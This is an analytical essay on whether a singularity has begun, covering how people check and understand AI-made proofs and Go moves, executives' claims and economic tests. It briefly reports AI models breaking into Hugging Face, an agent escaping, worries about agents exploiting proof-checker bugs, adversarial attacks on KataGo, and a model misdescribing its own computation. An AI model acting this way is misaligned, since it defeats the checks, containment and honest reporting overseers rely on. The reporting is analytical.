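This reply to Vinge works only if the forecaster knows what the stronger mind is trying to do and has good evidence of its strength. Chess normally provides both, but ratings can mislead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines, in more than 97% of games. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15, although ratings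 would have favored KataGo against both him and the program.

Outside games, people often don't know a smarter mind's aim either, so Vinge's claim is stronger there. But they can still study what it has done, even if they couldn't have predicted it.

### Four things people can do with a result

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know every part of it that bears on whether its result is justified. The opacity is "essential" if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Length alone can make a process opaque. At one step a second, a person would need about 32 years to go through a calculation with a billion steps.

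An AI result can contain parts that nobody has ever understood, which makes it opaque in a different way from earlier complex machines. Damien Sullivan remarked in the 1998 discussion that, by some accounts, no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747. Some engineer presumably understands each part, though, so the engineers understand the plane between them.

Faced with such a result, people may be able to do any of the following.

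- **Check it:** establish that it is right, with a machine's help if necessary.
- **Follow it:** go through the steps and see that each one is sound.
- **Explain why it holds:** identify the idea that makes it work, well enough to use that idea elsewhere.
- **Explain the system that found it:** say how the machine arrived at it.

The puzzle of covering a cut-down chessboard with 31 dominoes illustrates four kinds of understanding. If a program tries every arrangement and none works, people can check the answer by running another program, and with enough patience they could follow the search. Only the argument about the colours of the squares explains why the dominoes can't cover the board, and that argument doesn't show how anyone thought of it. Altman's proposal to limit AI so that people can still understand it could refer to any of the four.

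### What Go and chess players learned from machines

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators. AlphaGo, which had learned partly from records of human games, estimated the chance of a person playing that move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move. But a win doesn't prove that any particular move was good, and to check a single move, people need a program stronger than the players.

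Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used such a program to test whether professionals had caught up. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* covers more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. For each position, the program estimated the chance of winning after the professional's move and after its own preferred move. If its move gave a 52% chance and the professional's gave 49%, the professional had lost three percentage points. The analysis used 58 billion simulated game patterns.

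Professionals made significantly better moves once superhuman programs had appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play. This is strong evidence that people learned something from the machines, but it doesn't show that they understood it, because the study measures quality by agreement with a program. A player who had memorised the openings the program rates highest would also score well.

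A chess experiment came closer to testing understanding. AlphaZero had overtaken the best existing chess engine within hours of starting to learn. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas, in the form of patterns of internal activity that accompanied its choice of one plan over another. They kept the patterns that seemed new compared with human games and that a second network could learn from examples. They then turned to four leading grandmasters.

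1. The grandmasters tried to solve chess puzzles that illustrated the patterns.
2. They saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles.
3. They tried new puzzles that illustrated the same patterns.

All four players found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last round than in the first. The positions were new, so the players couldn't have memorised the answers. However, the study was very small, with four players and a few dozen puzzles each, and a couple of lucky answers could account for part of the gain. The researchers had also discarded the patterns that a second network could not learn, so the result shows that some of AlphaZero's knowledge can be taught, but not how much.

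In both games, the machine produced its result first, and people came to understand it slowly and only in part. They understood as much as they did because they could keep consulting the machine.

### Computer proofs before 2026

Mathematicians first faced the problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced all possible maps to nearly 2,000 configurations, which a computer spent more than 1,000 hours checking. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no person could read through and check such a proof, so anyone who accepted it was relying on something like an experiment.

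Other mathematicians cut the list to 633 configurations in the 1990s. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a formal proof, whose every step a computer program can check, which removed any serious doubt about correctness. But fifty years after Appel and Haken, there is still no proof that a person could reasonably work through by hand. Mathematicians have always known the general strategy, but they still have no short explanation of why four colours suffice.

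Formalizing a proof can also help people understand it. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, was not entirely sure of his proof of what he thought might be his most important theorem. In December 2020 he publicly explained why it was worth checking in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Volunteers had verified the crucial part by the following summer, and Scholze said the work had shown him what made his argument succeed. The volunteers had to understand each step to write the code, but when AI agents write it, people can be certain that a proof is correct without understanding why.

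### How people checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers s. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. The zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from the standard estimate, and the conjecture implies a tight limit on that difference.

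In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had made a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a family of related functions that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper.

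Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, answered all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) a day after the release.

| Question | Answer |
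|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what the Riemann hypothesis says? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does it prove that statement and not another? | Yes. Two independent tools compared them |
| Could it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several separately written checkers accepted it |

The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof without anyone having to read the 17 million lines. They needed to understand the statement being proved, which is a couple of lines long, and to have good reason to trust the checkers.

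Both requirements still involve human judgement. If the statement in Mathlib had been subtly wrong, every checker would have approved a proof of a different statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) notes that Gomes and Kontorovich wrote another formal version of the hypothesis, and that nobody on the project had tried to prove formally that the two are equivalent.

Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, which led to a short spike in discoveries during 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving its theorem, though Breitner has never seen one try unless someone asked it to. In response, he wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of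 the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche checked the proof's 1.5 million declarations in a little over three minutes.

### How much of the Riemann proof people can follow

Reading the original code at one line a second, day and night, would take a person more than six months, and only one of its 175,000 files contained explanatory comments. Alpöge said that a written version ran to over 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later called that figure a "joke". The real length was about 60,000 pages.

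Most of that length turned out to be unnecessary. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code, and the rest built the mathematical tools it needed. Volunteers who tried to delete unused code could remove only about 8%. But on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. They also released a version of about 300,000 lines with guides for human readers. Jay estimates that the short version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages, but that relies on the joke figure. Using 60,000 pages instead gives about 310, though denser code probably takes more words per line to explain.

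People can already explain the proof's outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps.

1. A certain weighted sum over the primes stays below a bound throughout stretches of numbers as far out as one likes.
2. A zero with a real part above ½ would push the sum past that bound, so no such zero exists.
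3. The zeros in question come in pairs that mirror each other across the line at ½. A zero on the left would need a partner on the right, so there are none on the left either.

The hard part is proving the bound. The proof uses long chains of "theta lifts", which carry information from one family of highly symmetric functions to another. Claude suggested using chains of about √X links for a sum of length X, and Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

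The human account of the bound itself is still incomplete. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen assumptions without proving any of them outright. Alpöge had steered the search towards the right setting, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He released the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it, and he relied on Claude to reconstruct the timeline of their discovery.

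How long the gap will last is uncertain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas, according to Torres, while Alpöge expects short arguments fairly soon. The rewrite supports Alpöge's view on length, but shorter code is not an explanation, as the four-colour theorem shows. Many mathematicians are trying to understand the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes hundreds crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it.

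A readable proof is not necessarily more likely to be correct. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, claimed to prove the same result. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

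### AI proofs that people can read

The Riemann proof is an extreme case. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how far people had "digested" them. All three have Lean proofs and became public at about the same time.

| Result | State of the human account |
|---|---|
| An ideal fluid without friction can develop a singularity | A readable paper |
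| A fluid with friction can do so too, without any outside force | A broadly clear strategy, but a paper that needs more work |
| The generalised Riemann hypothesis | Lean code only |

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, an earlier step towards the Riemann hypothesis, says that the zeros keep at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie, without placing them all on the middle line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had understood the AI's proof by mid-October, unlike other recent AI proofs.

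Claude's answer to the invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic posted on 2 December, is short enough to read in an afternoon. The problem concerns operators, which are linear rules for transforming vectors. An invariant subspace is a smaller flat slice of the space that the operator maps into itself. If an operator doubles horizontal distances and leaves vertical ones alone, the horizontal axis is invariant. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every operator on a complex space of finite dimension maps some line into itself, which lets mathematicians break complicated operators into simple pieces. The open problem was whether something similar always holds in a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of ordinary space.

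In a five-page paper, Claude constructs an operator on a Hilbert space that maps no closed subspace into itself except the zero point and the whole space. That such an operator exists was far from obvious to experts. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had found the first one on a more general kind of space, posted a preprint arguing that none exists on a Hilbert space.

Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself then rebuilt the Lean version from scratch, as described in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). Three separate checkers accepted it, and Go Check Yourself confirmed that its statement concerns Hilbert spaces, not the more general spaces in which counterexamples already existed. Specialists can therefore check and follow the result. They may still wonder what feature of Hilbert space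 allows the counterexample, and the paper is only days old.

A readable paper and a Lean proof of the same theorem can contain different arguments. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but someone who reads the paper is not following the argument that the computer checked.

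### Old theorems that AI checked

AI has also produced formal proofs of theorems that people had already proved. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles completed the first proof in the 1990s with help from Richard Taylor. Buzzard began formalising it in 2024 and expected the work to take years. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formal proof. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher had written it in 11 days, as the company recounts in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

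Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The human proof of the theorem that classifies them fills about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

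Mathematicians can explain the main ideas of both theorems because people found them. But the classification had outgrown individual human understanding long before AI agents worked on it, since only a small number of specialists know the whole argument well. The agents settled whether the proof is right, which few people could judge, but did not make it easier to understand.

### The pace of results and its limits

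AI results can arrive faster than people can check them, because someone still has to confirm that each formal statement means what it should. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, describes preparing to write about AI when news came of the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and again the next week when the Navier–Stokes solution appeared. In October OpenAI released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt each. Torres notes that, more than a month later, nobody had yet run some of Buzzard's tests on many of them.

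According to the summary in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), Tao warned of a company running an enormous automated search in private and technically solving a problem while adding almost nothing to mathematics. Five days after his warning, people were arguing about whether that had just happened.

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and almost all had answered before OpenAI's release. People worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey measures career expectations, not understanding, but the two are connected because early-career researchers would normally do much of the work of turning an opaque proof into one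 that people can learn from.

People understand how some AI results were found, including recent records for elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. From that one solution, a geometric construction generates infinitely many others in fractions. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting solutions of this kind. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so people know how they worked and can check the new curves. Whether ranks can grow without limit is still unknown.

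An earlier project shows the same pattern. Researchers tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, on 67 mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known answer in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the researchers, thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results within a few months. He found the system's behaviour more puzzling than its answers. It did better when the prompts included encouragement such as "You can do this", and the team doesn't know why.

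### How much of a model researchers can explain

Interpretability researchers try to answer questions of that kind, but they can still explain only a small part of what happens inside large models. One of the most detailed attempts is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, whose components tend to respond to recognisable things, such as a place name or a rhyme. They then traced which components influenced one another on the way to an answer.

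The method gave insight that the researchers considered satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warned that even then it captured only a fraction of the mechanisms at work. In the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the best substitute for a small research model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. According to Anthropic, people needed a few hours to understand what the method found for a prompt of only tens of words.

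Researchers can't rely on a model to explain how it reached a correct answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from human writing and the method it actually used from training on sums. The timeline that Claude gave Alpöge might be more reliable, since it came from a search of what had happened, but it records what they tried rather than the network's internal computation.

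OpenAI instead built models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a model's weights to be zero. The parts of the network needed for simple tasks were then roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. But such models are far less efficient to train and run, so the method does not yet work for leading systems.

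The original written version of the Riemann proof ran to about 60,000 pages, or 24 million words at 400 words a page. If researchers could explain the computation behind every 50 words in three hours, the whole text would take about 700 working years, not counting abandoned attempts. This assumes the method always works, but it succeeded on about a quarter of prompts for a much weaker model. Interpretability tools have presumably improved since 2025, and AI can do some of the work, but the models to be explained have also become far more capable.

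### Which achievements machines have outrun

| Result | Can people check it? | Can people follow it? | Can people explain why it holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Go and chess moves | With a stronger program | Often | Partly, after years of study |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes, by machine | In outline | Not yet, for the central bound |
| Invariant subspace problem | Yes, by machine and by reading | Yes | Too early to say |
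| Fermat's Last Theorem and finite simple groups | Yes, by machine | Yes, in the human proofs | Yes, from the human proofs |

People can still check machines' results in mathematics, as long as they can state precisely what they want proved and have time to confirm that statement. In a few cases, most clearly the Riemann proof, machines have produced results that people could not follow and explain, though people have begun to understand some of this work with the machines' help. People are furthest behind in explaining the systems themselves. In all of these cases, nobody can explain how the system arrived at its result, even for the five-page counterexample that any specialist can read.

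Results are also easiest to check in mathematics. There is no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for a drug, an economic policy or a plan for training the next AI model. When people cannot follow a result of that kind, trying it may be the only way to establish that it is right.

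## Claims that the singularity has begun, set against economic data

In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun, citing the AI-assisted proofs of 2026 as part of his evidence. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the founders of the payments company Stripe had already made similar claims. Few of them explained what would count as a singularity, so their claims are hard to test. Economic data can test one version, that change is happening faster than society can keep up with.

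### Altman's three statements

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His main evidence was that people were already using AI to do AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also cited scientists who told him they were two or three times as productive as before, though METR's trial with software developers showed that people can badly misjudge their own productivity. Fortune (2025) reported that his claim of a takeoff caused heated argument on social media.

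Much of the essay is reassuring. Altman expected people in the 2030s to love their families and swim in lakes as before, and thought living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable". He also made testable predictions. He correctly expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026, and said robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027.

In July 2026 Altman went further, saying on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Altman didn't define the term, so journalists supplied their own definitions. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes it to mean AI that surpasses humans. The Week's *Have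 we reached the AI singularity?* describes a point at which people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. Journalists thus read the same remark as a claim about self-improvement, about the arrival of general AI, and about the limits of human understanding.

By December, Altman was saying that "the SF crowd" (people in San Francisco) were right that the singularity was about to start. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him asking what daily life will be like once AI makes discoveries at an "incredible rate".

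Altman described humanity as past the event horizon in 2025, in the singularity in July 2026, and on the eve of it that December. His descriptions moved backwards even though the models improved enormously over those 18 months. He may use "singularity" loosely in conversation, but then his statements can't be used to measure AI progress.

### The other speakers

Musk said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity", and repeated the claim in the summer, arguing that AI was already superhuman at many things. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was more cautious, saying in May that humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, avoids the word and prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

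Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded Stripe, gave the most precise date. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, quotes their August letter to investors, in which they said that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st" and that Stripe had operated on that basis since. They conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

Clark (2026) gave the fullest argument that the singularity has begun. *Import AI 477* prints his lecture to the IMF's meeting in Bangkok, in which he defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology until people struggle to keep up. He believed that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". Besides mathematics, he cited viruses that researchers had designed with AI, trials of drugs largely designed by AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He contrasted these with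 the previous half-century, when countries employed ever more researchers and got less from each one.

| Speaker | Claim | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Past the event horizon | Self-improvement, though he expected people to keep up |
| Musk, 2026 | In the singularity | Arrival, though superhuman at "many things" is not general |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | In the foothills | Arrival, as something still ahead |
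| Altman, July 2026 | In the singularity | Unclear |
| The Collisons, August 2026 | Entered on 1 January | Understanding, in the sense of change that outruns society |
| Clark, October 2026 | Begun this year | Understanding, in the sense of science too fast to keep up with |
| Altman, December 2026 | On the eve | Understanding, in the sense of being able to follow and predict |

Clark's examples support a more modest claim than the one he made. They show that AI can contribute to research at the highest level in several fields, but not that science as a whole has sped up. He himself writes that the whole pace of progress will rise "in the coming years". A drug in a trial still takes years to reach patients, however fast AI designed it.

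### A singularity that nobody notices

Altman wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that each wonder soon becomes routine. He described progress as one smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. His version has neither the runaway that Good expected, with each machine designing a better one until people were left far behind, nor the rupture that Vinge expected, after which existing models of the world would be useless.

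That is true of exponential curves, but it weakens his claim. If a quantity doubles every year, the coming year always adds as much as the whole past did. This was as true in 1990 as in 2025, so no point on the curve can be singled out as an event horizon. Kevin Kelly made much the same objection to Kurzweil's chart, on which the singularity was always "now". "Larval" self-improvement doesn't provide a starting date either, since engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades.

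Nick Bostrom offers a better defence of an unnoticed singularity. As The Week reports, he compares it to falling into a black hole, where someone can cross the event horizon and be cut off for ever while "everything still seems the same as before". On this view, ordinary daily life doesn't show whether we have crossed the horizon, so anyone who says "we are past" it needs other evidence. Bostrom himself saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, and compared current AI to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

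An event horizon is also a point of no return. Gary Marcus objected that people could still shut AI off if they wanted to, and that greed was the main reason they didn't. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models in the Hugging Face break-in were pursuing a task people had set, and that OpenAI was able to stop them. He would want to see AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself before calling it a singularity. Neither Good nor Vinge made that a condition, so Jackson's argument is stronger against the claim that AI has escaped control than against the claim that it is improving itself.

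In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his views but accused him of trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine. Mowshowitz thinks that by default it won't be. By late 2026 Altman had moved some way towards his critics on this point and no longer assumed that people would keep up unaided.

### A limit on how far AI may outrun people

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

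Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal omits where the first limit should be, who would check, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That is a little harsh, since a threshold that depends on safeguards could stop a company that had none. But if a limit has no number or enforcer, each company decides for itself when it has done enough.

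Another difficulty is OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. OpenAI also says that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and perplexity doesn't measure that. A cap on perplexity could have allowed the whole improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which barely changed OpenAI's figures. Perplexity is also a poor way to compare models with people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models. By that measure, AI overtook people years ago, long before anyone had trouble following it.

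Anthropic announced restrictions on the same day. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and postponed the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. If models arrive every month or two, two weeks is a noticeable but short delay.

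### What the speakers stand to gain

All of these speakers benefit if investors and customers believe them. The Collisons were writing to Stripe's investors. Stripe earns fees on payments, so it gains when people expect a boom in new businesses. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Clark spoke. He told readers that he was both narrating AI progress and helping to cause it, and that he tried to be clear about his own culpability. Axios reports that Richard Socher's start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, was leaving to start a company with a similar aim.

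A speaker's stake in a claim is a reason to check it, but not evidence that it is false. Stakes also predict speakers' behaviour less well than one might expect. Jensen Huang dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up", although his company, Nvidia, sells the chips on which most AI runs and few people have gained more from excitement about the technology. OpenAI says that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost".

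Landymore found it comic that the head of a leading AI company worried about the speed of AI as if he could do nothing about it. OpenAI answers that shared rules are necessary because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind. This is a real problem in any race, but a company that wanted its rivals to slow down would make the same argument.

Marcus wrote that none of the executives "has actually defined what they mean". This is a fair criticism of Musk, and of Altman in July, but Clark did give a definition. Marcus also complains that employers who boast of replacing staff with AI later quietly rehire people, which he calls the Klarna Effect.

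### Religion and science fiction

Long before 2026, critics went deeper than the charge of hype and argued that belief in the singularity is a religious hope in technical language. The philosopher John Gray argued in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) that people have repeatedly looked to science for the escape from death that religion used to promise, and he counted Kurzweil among them. Gizmodo's *Why the Singularity isn’t going to happen* compares the singularity to a Sunday-school Heaven and describes meeting a believer who expected potato chips to induce ecstasy afterwards.

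In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Sam Kahn (2026) saw no particular reason to expect Musk's prediction that "money won't matter in 2036" to come true, and concluded that Musk was offering a vision of the end times and also selling something. Matteo Wong and Charlie Warzel ended their *Atlantic* article, *The Singularity Is Not What It Seems*, with the line "It's not God in the machine; it's us." In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticised technology "prophets" who present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

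The origin of a belief is weak evidence of whether it is true. Someone may hope for immortality and still be right about how fast AI is improving. The charge is still useful because it identifies two signs to look for: a promised date that is postponed whenever the event fails to happen, and a claim that no event could refute. Some of the dated predictions of the past century show the first sign. Musk's forecast about money doesn't show the second, since anyone will be able to check it in 2036. Estimates such as METR's, that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, resemble prophecy even less.

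John Quiggin made the economist's version of the case in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), two days after Clark's lecture. The post, dismissively subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", is mostly a reprint of his 2005 review of Kurzweil, which he thought already contained the analysis needed. In the review, he wrote that people whose lives revolve around computers experience rapid change, while progress outside that narrow sector had "slowed to a crawl". He noted that the average American spent longer in the car than a generation earlier, and that Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him in Australia, about as long as a steamship would have needed in his great-grandfather's day.

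This is a good warning about "the SF crowd", who see more of AI than almost anyone and may generalise from what they see. But the review is 21 years old, so it can't show whether AI has since started to change the rest of the economy.

### Does talk of a singularity distract people?

In Edge's *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted that a singularity was possible in principle, but compared it to an urban legend, plausible enough to repeat and with an enjoyably frightening ending. He mainly objected that it distracted people from a nearer danger. He feared that they would hand control to machines that could not think, and lose the habit of understanding the world for themselves. He thought people could fall behind machines through laziness, even if the machines were not clever.

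Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a related charge of distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain, and preregistered their plans before collecting data. Participants read randomly assigned news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harms it was already doing, such as bias, or stressed its benefits. The researchers then asked them how worried they were about various risks.

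Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe and left their concern about immediate harms about as high as before. If people had a fixed amount of worry, that concern should have fallen. In every condition, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is strong evidence against one form of the charge, because the sample was large and random assignment rules out the possibility that worried people choose different news. It is weaker evidence on the form that matters to governments. Parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited budgets, so both may have to choose even if the public can worry about two things at once. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, not the effect of years of coverage. The executives' statements in 2026 were mostly cheerful. Altman called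 the singularity "hugely positive", which may distract people in a different way from a warning of disaster.

### What an economic singularity would look like

The economist William Nordhaus defined the singularity as the hypothesis that information technology and AI will cross some boundary, after which improvements cascade through the economy and growth keeps accelerating. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, published in its final form in 2021, he took growth above 20% a year as the sign that the singularity had happened. At that rate, output doubles in under four years, compared with 35 years at 2% growth.

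Whether cheap computing can produce such growth depends on how easily it can replace other inputs. Scarce chips pose the same problem for AI research. In an economy that needed two halves of its work in fixed proportions, output would double once and then stop growing if AI took over one half and everyone moved to the other. At 20% growth a year, that doubling would take less than four years. If AI could also replace the remaining work, growth could continue.

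Quiggin (2005) explained the demand side of this in *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)* using the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much and spend the same in total. They spend more if the elasticity is above 1 and less if it is below 1. The table assumes that computing starts at 5% of the economy, that its price halves ten times and that spending on everything else stays the same.

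| Elasticity of demand | Spending on computing, compared with the start | Computing's final share of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/32 | 0.2% |
| 1 | The same | 5% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 63% |

In the first row, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy carries on as usual. In the last, most of the economy starts to improve at the speed of computing. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to about 70% once messages became digital. A sector growing at 70% adds 3.5 percentage points to economic growth if it is 5% of the economy, and about 44 points if it is 63%. Growth stays ordinary over the long run only if the elasticity is very close to 1. In 2005 Quiggin put it a bit above 1. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near but thought that even a small chance of such rapid growth was worth planning for, a more open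 position than his 2026 title suggests.

Nordhaus looked for economic signs of a singularity. On the demand side, he asked whether buyers spent a growing share of their money on information goods as prices fell. On the supply side, he asked whether computers and software were replacing labour and other kinds of capital. If they were, productivity growth should speed up, owners of capital should receive a rising share of income, and information technology should become a larger part of all capital. Most of his seven tests came out negative. The few trends that pointed towards a singularity were so slow that, if they continued, it would arrive around the end of the century or later.

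His data come from before the recent models, but some of the tests are easy to apply roughly to 2026. Companies have spent so much on data centres that information technology must now be a larger part of their capital. ABC News reported in July that the American economy increasingly relied on AI spending for growth. But this test is the easiest to misread, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone becomes more productive by using it, so a construction boom could end with no lasting rise in growth.

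Economic growth still does not meet the tests for a singularity. American labour productivity has risen by about 2% a year on average since the Second World War, and reaching Nordhaus's threshold would require far faster growth. Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with events and found that forecasters had been about right to expect little effect from AI on GDP and employment by 2026.

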